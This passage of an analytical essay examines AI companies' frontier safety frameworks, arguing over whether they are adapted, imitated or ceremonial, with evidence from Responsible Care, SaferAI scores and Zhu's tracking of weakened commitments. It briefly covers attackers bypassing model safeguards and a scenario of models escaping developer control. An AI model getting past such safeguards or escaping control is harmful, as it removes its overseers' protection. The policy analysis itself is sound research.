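The same result holds if capability grows exponentially. If the normal rate is r per year, doubling the speed for a year multiplies capability by e^(2r − r), or e^r, relative to the normal trend. Running at five times the normal speed for m months multiplies it by e^((5r − r) × m/12), or e^(rm/3). The two multipliers are equal when m is 3.

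The equivalence depends on taking "several months" to mean three and on treating progress in 2024 as typical. If OpenAI meant six months, its threshold would require an extra two years of progress, twice as much as Anthropic's. A company would also cross the two thresholds at different times, if it crossed both. One that progressed at three times the normal speed for years because of automation would cross Anthropic's threshold but never reach the speed OpenAI's requires.

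Anterola and colleagues then applied a common version, five times the trend for at least three months, to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. On an index that combines many benchmarks, Anthropic's models had gained 16 points in the 134 days since Claude Opus 4.5. An earlier 16-point gain, from Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had taken 357 days. The recent pace was therefore about 2.66 times the earlier one, short of the required five.

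The rate of progress was more than double the earlier trend, however. By then Anthropic had gained about 223 days (seven months) on that trend. Anterola and colleagues interpret Anthropic's threshold as requiring a gain of one year, but its wording also covers a doubling that Anthropic only expects. The benchmark scores, some of which Anterola and colleagues read from a chart, can't establish whether automation caused the faster progress. Even so, the same evidence is clearly below one company's threshold and arguably close to another's.

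The companies' circumstances don't seem to explain this. All three build very capable general-purpose models and employ large research teams. OpenAI measures progress by the time between its own model generations, which at least makes the threshold easy for its staff to apply. But nothing about their businesses makes five the right number for OpenAI or two the right number for Anthropic. Anterola and colleagues conclude that companies set their thresholds ad hoc, with little justification.

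The companies' biological thresholds are worded similarly but differ in their baselines. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all set their lower threshold at serious help for people with modest skills or resources. OpenAI measures that help against the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind measures it against a world without generative AI. Anthropic names no baseline, and in April 2026 it acknowledged that it was hard to be confident whether a model had passed the threshold.

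Google DeepMind judged in November 2025 that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the company's threshold. OpenAI and Anthropic had already treated GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 as having reached their own thresholds, as a precaution. An outsider can't tell whether the models differed or only the companies' standards did.

### When a difference is only convenient

A sceptic could accept all these differences and still deny that they show adaptation, because any company that leaves out an expensive test can say the test didn't suit its business. Cohere's attention to insecure code looks like tailoring, for example, but it doesn't explain why Cohere set no capability thresholds, since a company can add the risks its customers care about and still keep the ones that might stop a release.

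Cyberattacks are a more troubling example for the claim that frameworks fit their developers' risks, because the company with the stronger model had no threshold for them. In April 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated attack against a company network, and it completed the whole attack in six of ten attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released the same month, did so in two of ten. OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as "High" and added safeguards. Anthropic had no cyber threshold, although it continued to test for the ability.

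Anthropic had argued in an earlier version of its policy that it wasn't yet clear where the threshold should be, and that the same skills could help defenders. That argument may have been sincere, and it was sensible for weaker models. But it was a reason to postpone the decision, and it became less persuasive as the models improved.

A developer can legitimately leave out part of a framework it adopts. *Knowledge Transfer as Translation* treats copying, addition, omission and alteration as four rules that an organisation might follow, each suited to different conditions, including how similar the adopter is to the source. A company whose model only generates images can point to that difference to justify omitting biological weapons. The omission is harder to justify for a company that builds a general-purpose language model.

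Some researchers are suspicious of adaptation in general. In *Fidelity, not adaptation, is essential for implementation*, Fixsen (2025) objects that people who adopt proven health programmes are often encouraged to change them. The franchise studies also give reason to be wary of early changes. But both arguments depend on the original working. Nobody has shown that Anthropic's framework, or anyone else's, prevents catastrophes, so a developer that departs from it isn't abandoning a proven method. This is a good reason to let developers experiment, though their own versions are unproven too.

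Evidence that a framework really fits its developer's circumstances would start with a stated reason that outsiders can check. "We set no threshold for biological weapons because our model scored no better than a search engine on these tests" is such a reason, but "our customers are businesses" is not enough. Ziosi and colleagues found that developers often leave the rationale for their frameworks' thresholds implicit, so this evidence is usually missing even where a company may have thought carefully about its choices.

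A company that honestly adapts a framework to its circumstances should sometimes make it stricter, because some circumstances, such as releasing open weights, call for more protection. If every change makes the framework easier to follow, convenience is the simpler explanation. Researchers could also compare companies in similar positions. Two developers that release open weights should share some unusual provisions that closed developers lack, even if neither has read the other's framework.

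The hardest test of whether developers adapt their frameworks would come when their circumstances change. xAI's limit on answers to restricted questions suits a model that stays on xAI's computers. Before releasing the weights of a model with dangerous knowledge of biology, xAI would instead need to measure what the model could do after somebody had removed its refusals. Cohere's framework might suit a model with little knowledge of biology, but it would need a new threshold if Cohere built a model that could guide a novice through laboratory work.

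## The case that adoption is largely ceremonial

A developer that leaves the expensive parts out of its framework may want a framework just to have one. The main theory of ceremonial adoption doesn't require bad faith. The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan developed it to explain why organisations such as schools and hospitals have elaborate rules that bear little relation to their staff's daily work.

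### Why organisations keep rules and work apart

Meyer and Rowan (1977) argue in *Institutionalized Organizations* that outsiders often can't judge an organisation's work directly, so they look for signs of good management, such as a personnel department, a safety programme or a team of economists. The economists' forecasts reassure investors before a plan is carried out and help managers defend themselves if it fails, even if nobody reads or believes the forecasts. An organisation with the expected features gains trust, money and a better chance of survival, whether or not those features improve its work.

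The expected features then interfere with the work, because they are general rules and the work consists of particular cases. A national curriculum, for example, may not suit the pupils in a particular class. Outsiders also want different things from the organisation. It could refuse to comply, but it would lose their support. It could admit that a rule doesn't fit, but that would defeat the purpose of having the rule. Or it could promise to reform, but that would imply that its present arrangements aren't good enough.

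Organisations usually find it easier to keep a rule and let the work diverge from it, which is called decoupling. Managers leave daily decisions to professionals, state their goals vaguely and avoid collecting figures that would show whether the rule works. Hospitals, in Meyer and Rowan's phrase, "treat, not cure, patients". Everyone assumes that everyone else is acting in good faith. Inspections would call that assumption into question, so managers avoid them, and boards and government agencies often avoid carrying them out.

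Meyer and Rowan call this confidence "in no way fraudulent", since staff often work hard behind the scenes to make things turn out well. Later research found that decoupling, the separation of policy from practice, need not be deliberate. *Faking it or muddling through?* (Crilly, Zollo and Hansen, 2012) reports on 359 interviews across 17 multinational companies. Companies under identical pressures decoupled for different reasons. Where local managers responded without coordination from the centre, the gap was sometimes intentional and sometimes emerged unplanned.

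The 1977 article proposed hypotheses without testing them, and limited them to organisations whose output is hard to judge. A carmaker has less room for ceremony than a school, because customers can inspect each car. AI developers seem to be in both positions. Customers soon find out whether a model writes good code, but nobody can observe how far a developer has reduced the chance of an attack that hasn't happened. If the theory is right, we should expect developers to manage their products closely and their protection against catastrophes much more loosely.

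### Broken rules and ineffective rules

Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, distinguish two kinds of decoupling. In policy–practice decoupling, an organisation doesn't follow its own rules. In means–ends decoupling, it follows the rules but they don't achieve their purpose. Bromley and Powell think the second kind has become more common and more consequential, as demands for transparency make it harder to ignore a rule openly.

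xAI provides an example of the first. In July 2025 it released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers normally report test results, although its framework had committed it to sharing such results. The framework was still a draft, which is a partial excuse.

The second kind is harder to spot. Using developers' own figures for models released up to July 2025, Bengio and colleagues report that attackers given ten attempts could get past major models' safeguards about half the time. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, p, then 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.5, and p is about 6.7 per cent.

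A company might test its safeguard against single attempts and find that it stopped 93 per cent of them. It could then truthfully report that it had installed and tested the safeguard its framework called for. An attacker who made fifty independent attempts would still get through at least once about 97 per cent of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, since attackers learn from their failures and some attacks never work, but the example shows how a company could keep its promise without providing much protection.

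Bromley and Powell expect that under means–ends decoupling, when nobody can tell whether the rules work, organisations add more internal structures to monitor them, keep reforming and often divert resources from their main goals. On this account, a company that revises its framework every few months may be learning, or it may have no way of finding out what works.

### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

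The closest industrial precedent for safety frameworks is Responsible Care, which the main American chemical trade association launched in 1989. The industry's reputation had worsened sharply, most obviously after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent between 1980 and 1990.

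Every member of the association had to adopt the programme, which included six codes covering more than 100 management practices. The codes required these practices without setting performance targets. Members had to reduce waste continually, for example, but each chose its own target, and a company could have complied by using less paper in its offices. Members assessed themselves once a year. A board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

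King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, asked whether members cut pollution faster than other chemical companies. They used the toxic emissions reports that American law required from plants, covering 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, then estimated what each plant should emit given its size and line of business. They subtracted this estimate from the plant's actual emissions to get its relative emissions, and measured how much that figure improved each year.

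King and Lenox found no evidence that members improved faster, and some evidence that they improved more slowly. The gap was 0.045 a year, or about a ninth of the standard deviation in firms' annual improvement. When they looked only at changes within each firm, the gap was in the same direction but could have been due to chance. That method relies mostly on the few firms that joined or left during the period, so it would probably have missed a modest effect.

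Companies that polluted more than expected for their size and business were also more likely to be members. After the programme began, non-members' annual rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points and members' by less than 2. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn attention to the companies outside it. Members may also have reported their early emissions more carefully and so looked dirtier than they were. The statistical models explained only a small part of the variation between firms.

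A second study found a larger effect in the same direction. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, followed 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and tried to correct for companies choosing whether to join. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent, at a time when plants in general were cutting theirs by about 4 per cent a year. But *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, by Li, Khanna and Vidovic, lists several studies that found participants improved, including a separate one on industrial accidents by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger.

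From 2005 the association required members to be certified by an outside body. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, compared 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found no statistically discernible average effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities.

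A certifier can address policy–practice decoupling by confirming that a company has the management system it promised, but the system may still do little to reduce pollution. The law had also caught up with much of Responsible Care. According to Quality Digest, only a quarter of the programme went beyond legal requirements by 2002, down from 87 per cent in the late 1980s. If non-members had to do most of the same things, certification could make less difference.

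Unlike Responsible Care, most safety frameworks set thresholds at which the company must act. But developers write their own targets and judge their own compliance. Outsiders have no equivalent of the toxic emissions data that King and Lenox used, so nobody could now repeat their study on AI developers, even with full access to the frameworks.

### What the frameworks commit companies to

If a framework's main purpose is to reassure outsiders, its text should leave the company free to carry on much as before. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, first released in December 2025, Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI tested how demanding these texts are. They scored twelve developers from 0 to 100 per cent on each of 65 criteria drawn from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Wording such as "we may consider" earned less than "we will".

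Anthropic scored highest overall, with 34 per cent, followed by OpenAI with 33. Cohere scored lowest, with 8, and the median was 18. Stelling and colleagues also combined the best scores that any developer achieved on each criterion. A company that adopted all its peers' best provisions would score 54 per cent, three times the median.

| Area | Median score | Best peer practice | Gap in percentage points |
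|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% | 31 |
| Analysing risks and setting limits | 17% | 39% | 22 |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% | 33 |
| Governance | 20% | 75% | 55 |
| Overall | 18% | 54% | 36 |

Meyer and Rowan's theory would predict some of the gaps. No developer set a measurable standard for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum share of bypass attempts that could succeed. Seven scored zero for internal audit. None promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference. Anthropic did commit to a third-party review about once a year, but limited it to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Like certification in the chemical industry, such a review could show whether a company follows its rules, but not whether those rules work.

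Stelling and colleagues also found that on 16 of the 65 criteria, the best score went to a developer outside the five with the most capable models. They suggest that companies further from the frontier may find ambitious promises easier to make, because they face less pressure to carry them out. G42, for instance, came third overall and promised annual external audits. But SaferAI had helped to write G42's framework, so its writers may have known what SaferAI considers good practice.

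The scores measure what companies wrote, not what they do. The 54 per cent is also artificial, because no company has tried to operate under the best clauses from all twelve documents, and provisions that work at one developer may not suit another.

### What OpenAI's framework requires and permits

Affordance analysis examines a framework's text in more detail. Designers use "affordance" for what an object makes easy, difficult or impossible for its user. A locked door prevents entry, while a "no entry" sign only discourages it. Applied to a policy, the method sorts each provision by whether it requires, permits or merely encourages the company to do something.

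Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) applied this method to the framework OpenAI published in April 2025. They put their conclusion in their title, *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices*.

The passages that Stelling and colleagues quote show how someone could conclude that adoption is largely ceremonial. OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it releases a model at its "High" threshold, but it describes particular measures only as "potential safeguards", so it can choose others. Its Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes recommendations, but the company's leaders can decide without the group and are responsible for "all final decisions, including accepting residual risks". A board committee can review those decisions and the board can reverse them, but neither has to.

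OpenAI's clearest commitment is that if a model reaches the "Critical" threshold, the company will halt further development until it has adequate safeguards. But even here, the company's own leaders decide whether a model has reached the threshold and whether the safeguards are adequate.

This sort of analysis shows what a company could do without breaching its framework, but not what it will do. OpenAI's caution over GPT-5, for example, may have gone further than its framework required. Most rules also leave the final decision to somebody, and a framework that left no room for judgement would probably work badly in a field that changes this quickly. Still, if a company can release a dangerous model without breaching its framework, anyone who relies on the framework is relying on the company's leaders.

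Noncommittal wording also means that outsiders may never see a broken promise. Meyer and Rowan thought organisations protected themselves by stating vague goals and avoiding inspection. A developer that writes "may" instead of "will" gets the same protection from its wording.

### The signatories that published nothing

Six companies that signed the Seoul commitments, including Mistral and Z.ai, had no framework in December 2025 and still haven't published even a vague one. None of them appears in Zhu's collection of September 2026, about nineteen months after the deadline.

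These companies haven't adopted a framework, so only their signatures could be ceremonial. The 2024 announcement brought the original signers immediate favourable publicity, and they could put off adopting one without losing their place on METR's list of signatories.

The ceremonial account also has slight difficulty explaining why these six companies didn't publish a framework. If a few pages of general promises are enough to gain legitimacy, all six could have written them. Perhaps their customers and governments didn't care, as may be true of Z.ai and its Chinese regulators. But this explanation needs independent evidence of what each company's audience wanted. Without it, the theory could explain publishing and not publishing equally well.

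### Immature methods, public promises and the effect of time

Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that low scores may reflect how young the field is. Aviation and nuclear power had decades to develop their methods, and nobody yet knows how to calculate the probability that a new model will contribute to a catastrophe.

Immature methods can explain why no developer does well on risk analysis, but not why most left out governance practices that already existed. Banks and nuclear operators have long had risk committees, risk officers and internal auditors, and AI developers could borrow these arrangements. If immature methods were the main problem, developers should therefore score much higher on governance than on risk analysis. The best governance provisions do score far higher, at 75 per cent against 39 for risk analysis, but the median developer scores 20 per cent on governance and 17 on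 risk analysis.

The developers may have had those practices without writing them down. Google DeepMind scored only 12 per cent on governance, yet it belongs to a large listed company that certainly has auditors and a board. A company that cared only about appearances should have been eager to advertise them. One reason to leave them out is that a precise promise can become a liability, especially now that California can fine a developer for violating its own framework. Sparse documents are therefore about as consistent with legal caution as with ceremony.

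Defenders of frameworks can also argue that a public promise gives critics and employees something to hold a company to. Grok 4's missing model card is a small example, since critics could point to xAI's own words. Anthropic and G42 made this easier for their staff by promising anonymous channels for reporting breaches, and Anthropic also said it would not use non-disparagement agreements to stop people from raising safety concerns.

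Responsible Care offers some support for this argument. According to Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, a federal report found that King and Lenox's research directly helped reform the programme. But the researchers could check the industry's promises only because a law had forced plants to publish their emissions. Although criticism helped change the programme's rules, the later studies detected no further change in emissions or accidents.

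Criticism has more force when someone can act on it. King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the American nuclear industry's safety body, which was backed by a government regulator. The body twice shared its assessment of a plant with the regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown.

Companies may also be more likely to keep promises that outsiders can check. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which AI companies fulfilled their earlier voluntary commitments inconsistently. They did best on measures such as watermarking AI-generated content and worst on securing model weights. Outsiders can check for a watermark much more easily than they can inspect a company's security, so we would expect this pattern if companies were responding to public pressure. But companies have good reasons to keep their security measures secret, so some may have done more than the study could detect.

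The most hopeful reply is that ceremonial adoption can turn into real practice. A company may create a safety post for appearances, but the person who takes it may believe in the work, hire others and gradually become difficult to overrule. Meyer and Rowan allowed for something like this when they wrote that displays of commitment bind people to act in good faith. Stelling and colleagues likewise think the current frameworks work better as tools for internal learning than for holding companies to account, and a company can learn from a document that outsiders find too vague.

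Responsible Care had about twenty years to become more than ceremonial, but the studies of pollution found little sign that it did. That is discouraging, though chemical companies did not face the prospect of their products becoming much more dangerous each year. The leading AI developers have already had to decide what to do about models that approach their thresholds, and such decisions may force them to give their frameworks real content or to loosen them. If the frameworks are becoming more than ceremonial, later versions should commit companies to more than the first ones did, and people in the jobs the frameworks created should sometimes be able to delay a release.

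## What successive revisions of the frameworks show

Later versions of the frameworks have mostly committed companies to less than the versions they replaced. Zhu tracked individual commitments from one version to the next and found that 75 per cent of the material changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. But companies also added many new commitments and explained some of the most important loosenings at length, so this figure isn't enough to tell whether the frameworks are ceremonial.

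Revisions help distinguish between the three explanations. If developers are adapting their frameworks, revisions should tighten some rules as well as loosen others. If they are imitating rivals, revisions should follow rivals' changes. If the frameworks are ceremonial, revisions should quietly loosen limits.

### How Zhu traced the changes

By September 2026, only seven of the twelve developers had issued a second version. Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic and NVIDIA had not, although all twelve frameworks include plans for updates. AI has changed a great deal since February 2025, so an unrevised framework is at least a weak sign that few people at the company work with it, though the first version may still suit the company.

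Zhu traced twelve revisions by the other seven developers. Zhu counted any statement that binds a company to a practice as a commitment, whether it says the company "must" follow the practice or only "may". A change is material if it alters what the commitment covers, what triggers it, who carries it out, how strongly it binds, what the company discloses or what follows from a result. When a commitment became tighter in one respect and looser in another, Zhu recorded it as weakened. This produced 710 entries, including 173 new commitments. About 57 per cent of the existing commitments had changed materially by the next version.

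Zhu then compared each change with what the company had published about the revision, such as a changelog or a blog post. An account passed if someone who read nothing else would learn that the commitment had changed and in which direction. Some accounts were too vague to pass. Microsoft, for example, had promised to discuss improvements to its framework every six months and changed this to every twelve. In its changelog, the company wrote of "adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations", which doesn't reveal that the discussions had become less frequent.

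Companies failed to announce 64 per cent of their material changes by Zhu's strict standard, which doesn't count a vague mention as an announcement, and 30 per cent by the lenient standard, which does. Both figures exclude xAI, which published no account of any of its four revisions.

| Revision | Weakened, removed or moved | Strengthened | Added | Not clearly announced (strict) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
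| Anthropic, October 2024 | 47 | 10 | 22 | 56% |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | 30 | 2 | 10 | 57% |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | 17 | 7 | 8 | 75% |
| Microsoft, February 2026 | 9 | 4 | 8 | 86% |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | 56 | 4 | 26 | 67% |
| Meta, April 2026 | 11 | 13 | 57 | 67% |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | 6 | 10 | 11 | 48% |
| Naver, July 2026 | 11 | 4 | 9 | 71% |
| xAI, four revisions, 2025–26 | 43 | 23 | 22 | No account |

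Some of the unannounced changes mattered. In its first framework, OpenAI promised to keep giving outside researchers and governments access to its models for testing. The second framework left outside evaluation to the company's discretion, and none of the twelve items in its changelog mentioned this.

Several companies also dropped numbers from their thresholds. Google DeepMind had given a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate as an example of dangerously fast AI progress. In September 2025 it removed the example, while announcing that it had "sharpened" its definitions. In June 2026 xAI replaced its limit on dishonesty, a rate below one in two on the MASK test, with a general judgement about whether risks are acceptable. Numbers are the easiest part of a framework for outsiders to check, though the old ones may have been badly chosen.

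### Inattention or decoupling

Companies were less likely to announce that they had weakened a commitment than that they had strengthened one. By the strict standard, they failed to announce 70 per cent of weakenings (130 of 187) and 52 per cent of strengthenings (28 of 54).

Zhu considers two explanations for the gaps in the accounts, inattention and decoupling. Specialised staff each see only part of what their organisation is doing, as the sociologist Diane Vaughan found in a study of the Challenger space shuttle disaster. Inattention of this kind would explain why there are gaps, but not why they are more common for weakened commitments. Decoupling would explain that difference, and Zhu prefers it, but doesn't infer that anyone meant to conceal anything.

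The evidence for this asymmetry is weaker than it looks from the two percentages. By the lenient standard, companies failed to announce 33 per cent of weakenings and 30 per cent of strengthenings, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Almost all of the difference comes from vague mentions, which account for 37 per cent of weakenings and 22 per cent of strengthenings. Companies may use vague wording to soften bad news, as Microsoft perhaps did with "adjusting", but somebody summarising a long document in a hurry would also be likely to write vaguely.

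Much of the gap also comes from Google DeepMind, which clearly announced 11 of the 17 strengthenings in its two revisions but none of the 23 weakenings. The other companies clearly announced 65 per cent of their weakenings and 59 per cent of their strengthenings.

Zhu found the gap in seven of the eight revisions that had an account. If each revision were equally likely to show the gap or not, seven or more would show it about 3.5 per cent of the time. But in Anthropic's 2026 revision the gap was only two percentage points, and Anthropic had strengthened four commitments. If one more of those four had been coded as unannounced, the count would have fallen to six, and six or more would occur by chance about 14 per cent of the time. The evidence for decoupling is therefore fairly good for Google DeepMind and only suggestive for the rest.

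Companies announced the most controversial changes that loosened their frameworks, including Anthropic's removal of its pledge to pause unilaterally and OpenAI's competitor clause. A company trying to hide bad news would have hidden these first, although critics would probably have found them anyway.

### How far to trust the coding

Zhu was the only person who coded the changes. A language model from Anthropic's Claude family helped with the first pass and repeated it three times, and two other Claude models coded a sample of fifty entries. Zhu wrote the rules they followed and settled the disagreements. The models' agreement shows that different models can apply Zhu's rules fairly consistently, but an independent person might have classified the changes differently.

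The coding of announcements is the least reliable part. On the sample, the two other models' labels matched Zhu's only 76 per cent of the time on whether the company had announced a change clearly, vaguely or not at all. The lenient rate fell from 53 to 30 per cent when Zhu re-examined the disputed entries, so it depends heavily on what counts as a vague mention. The strict rate fell only from 67 to 64 per cent, and the share of weakenings from 77 to 75.

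Using Claude to judge Anthropic's own policy could have biased the results, but there is no obvious sign that it favoured the company. In the final coding, 93 per cent of the changes to existing commitments in Anthropic's 2026 revision count as weakenings, compared with 75 per cent overall.

The rule about mixed changes affects the result more. It covers 54 entries, and leaving them out would lower the share of weakenings to 70 per cent. Counting them all as strengthenings would lower it to 58 per cent, which is still a majority.

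Including new commitments makes a larger difference, because the 75 per cent covers only changes to existing ones. With the 173 additions included, weakenings make up about 48 per cent of all material changes, and the rest are strengthened or new commitments. A third of the additions come from Meta's revision, and without Meta the share of weakenings would be 55 per cent.

Neither percentage measures whether a framework became stricter overall, because every commitment counts equally. A promise to publish a report every few months has the same weight as a promise to stop training a dangerous model. A company could therefore replace one important limit with ten minor procedures and appear to have strengthened its framework.

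A single entry can also leave out important details. In Zhu's coding of Anthropic's October 2024 revision, a commitment to pause became a commitment to "act promptly to reduce interim risk". But that version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* required any interim measures to provide the same level of assurance as the full safeguards. Under the policy, the company would also pause training of comparably capable models until its security was adequate. The revision gave Anthropic more room to avoid a pause but still required one in some cases.

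The same revision contains some of the best evidence of learning. Anthropic extended the maximum interval between its main rounds of testing from three months to six, explaining that testing every three months had left its teams less time to test thoroughly and develop better methods. This change loosened a commitment in response to experience, though outsiders have only the company's account of what its staff learned. Anthropic also added a threshold for automated AI research.

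### The exceptions at Google DeepMind and Meta

Two revisions in April 2026 show that companies don't always loosen their frameworks as their models improve. Google DeepMind strengthened 10 commitments, weakened 6 and added 11. Meta strengthened 13, weakened 11 and added 57, far more than any other company.

Meta's most visible change was to its rule for models at its "high" risk level, whose heading went from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". Meta stated this plainly in the changelog. The two rules differ less than their headings do. Under the old rule, Meta would withhold such a model and work to reduce its risk to moderate. The new rule allows Meta to release the model if it has strong evidence that its safeguards withstand deliberate attacks and reduce the risk to moderate. Zhu classified the change as mixed and therefore counted it as a weakening, but a reader could reasonably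 say that Meta had explained what it would take to release the model safely.

An earlier change at Meta is harder to defend. In March 2025, the month after it published its first framework, Meta replaced the file with an altered one under the same version number. The new text no longer applied the framework to models that match the best in the world, only to those that exceed them. Zhu found nine files that companies had replaced in this way, but only Meta's contained material changes.

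Neither April revision fits a single explanation. The many additions suggest that people at both companies were working on their frameworks, though new laws in California and Europe may have prompted some of the additions. But Google DeepMind did not clearly announce any of the six changes that weakened its framework.

### How competitor clauses spread

Competitor clauses test imitation more directly than overall counts do, because several leading developers adopted similar clauses within a short period. In April 2025 OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI's clause attracted the most attention, and Fortune (2025) reported criticism of it soon after it appeared.

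Under its conditions, OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had changed and publicly acknowledge the adjustment. It would also assess whether the adjustment meaningfully increased the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards at a more protective level.

Anthropic had put such a clause in a footnote to its policy in October 2024, six months before OpenAI did. Under it, Anthropic might lower its own required safeguards if another developer passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and so endangered the world. Anthropic reasoned that it would then be adding little to the existing danger. It promised in that case to acknowledge the overall risk, including the risk from its own models, and to press the American government for regulation. METR had proposed a similar exception in 2023.

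Google DeepMind followed in September 2025. According to Zhu, the third version of its framework, unlike the second, allows the company to consider marginal risk relative to competitors when it decides whether to deploy a model. Marginal risk is the extra danger that one company's model adds to what already exists.

Anthropic went further on 24 February 2026 with version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The previous version (2025) had described itself as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry, and states that the company can't commit to following the industry recommendations unilaterally.

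If a model can automate top-level AI research, the industry recommendation is for its developer to make a strong argument that even attackers backed by a leading state couldn't use or steal it to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's own plan for such a model includes ambitious security research, comprehensive records of its AI development and an outside review of its risk assessment, but doesn't guarantee that the model will be safe from those attackers.

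An appendix describes two situations in which Anthropic would still delay its work. If it had clear evidence that no competitor would soon match its most capable model, it would wait until it could argue strongly that the risk of catastrophe was contained. If it had strong evidence that every competitor with a model that capable could make that argument, it would wait until its own protections were at least as good as theirs.

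Version 3.0 reverses the effect of uncertainty about rivals. Under the 2024 footnote, Anthropic kept its safeguards unless it concluded that a rival was behaving dangerously. Under version 3.0, the duty to delay begins only when Anthropic has good evidence about its rivals. That evidence will often be missing because companies keep much of their work secret, and Anthropic says in the appendix that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in.

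Anthropic also promised to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguard if it had strong evidence that the safeguard was better and no more costly to introduce. Anthropic would first judge whether the safeguard worked, so this isn't imitation in the sense used here. The company wouldn't necessarily delay a model in the meantime.

Anthropic had kept both the industry recommendations and the appendix on competitors in version 3.4, which took effect in July 2026.

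### When a small addition to the risk is a good excuse

The argument from marginal risk is stronger for some dangers than for others. Suppose five developers have equally capable models, and an attacker who finds any one of them unprotected has a 2 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. If four are unprotected, protecting the fifth achieves nothing, because the attacker will use one of the others. Each developer could truthfully say this about its own model, but if all five protected their models, they would remove the whole risk.

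Now suppose the danger is a model escaping its developer's control, and each unprotected model has an independent 2 per cent chance of escaping and causing a catastrophe. Five unprotected models would carry a total risk of 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 9.6 per cent. Protecting one would reduce this to about 7.8 per cent, even if the other four stayed unprotected. The developer could still say that most of the risk remained, but not that its safeguards made no difference.

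A competitor clause is therefore easier to justify for help with weapons than for loss of control, since a rival's careless release doesn't make one's own model less likely to escape. Version 3.0 doesn't limit the argument to particular dangers. But if Anthropic relies on the argument, it must explain how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors' and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and Anthropic's separate trust must both approve.

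### The reasons Anthropic gave

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for abandoning its unilateral pledge. Tests had left it unsure whether its models had crossed some thresholds, which made it hard to persuade governments and other companies to act. American politics had moved towards competitiveness and growth. And some of the protections its policy called for at higher levels might be impossible for one company to achieve. It cited a report in which the research organisation RAND judged that security against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible".

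The difficulty with testing is the best evidence of adaptation, because Anthropic discovered it by applying its own framework. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer show that the risk was low. But a large laboratory trial didn't show that the risk was high either, and such trials took so long that more powerful models were available before they finished.

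The political reason is less convincing as a lesson from experience. METR had written in 2023 that it expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient. Anthropic also said that the situation it feared, in which careful developers pause while careless ones press ahead, had not yet arisen, so it was changing its policy because of what it expected rivals to do.

Anthropic staff who worked on the revision gave another reason for it, which the company's announcement didn't stress. Under the old policy, finding that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have forced a long pause, which created pressure to find that it hadn't. They argued that the company could be more honest about risk without that automatic consequence. They also thought that requirements nobody could meet in time were distracting people from useful safety work.

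This suggests that the old policy was more than ceremonial, since a purely ceremonial rule wouldn't have put pressure on anyone's judgement. But staff also doubted that any leading company would pause for long because of such a policy. If they were right, the pledge had already become partly ceremonial, and removing it made Anthropic's framework weaker but also less decoupled from what the company would actually do.

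*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the AI policy research centre GovAI, similarly prefers honesty about a company's limits to commitments the company won't keep. But the strict pledge had given employees and critics something to appeal to, and outsiders had relied on it. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in being free to continue, so its account of why it had to drop the pledge deserves more scrutiny than an explanation that went against its interests would.

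Anthropic's account of this revision ran to more than 14,000 words and explained the loss of the unilateral pledge in detail. Yet by Zhu's strict standard, it failed to announce 58 of the 86 material changes. It didn't mention 27 of those even vaguely, including the end of a commitment to keep a list of further abilities that might need stronger safeguards. Anthropic published marked-up comparisons for the previous revision and the next four, but not for this one, its largest.

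### Copying or common pressure

The order in which competitor clauses appeared is compatible with imitation. Anthropic wrote one first, OpenAI added one six months later, and Google DeepMind did so five months after that. OpenAI's staff had good reason to read a rival's policy, and a company that fears criticism for adding an exception will find it easier to add one after another company has.

The provisions are less alike than their dates suggest. Both Anthropic's footnote and OpenAI's clause depend on a rival lacking similar safeguards, and both require a public acknowledgement, but METR's earlier proposal had already included openness with employees and the authorities. Anthropic also promised to lobby for regulation, whereas OpenAI promised instead to remain more protective. Google DeepMind's provision is about weighing marginal risk in general. No two of the provisions share a phrase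 as distinctive as the one that links Microsoft's risk levels to OpenAI's.

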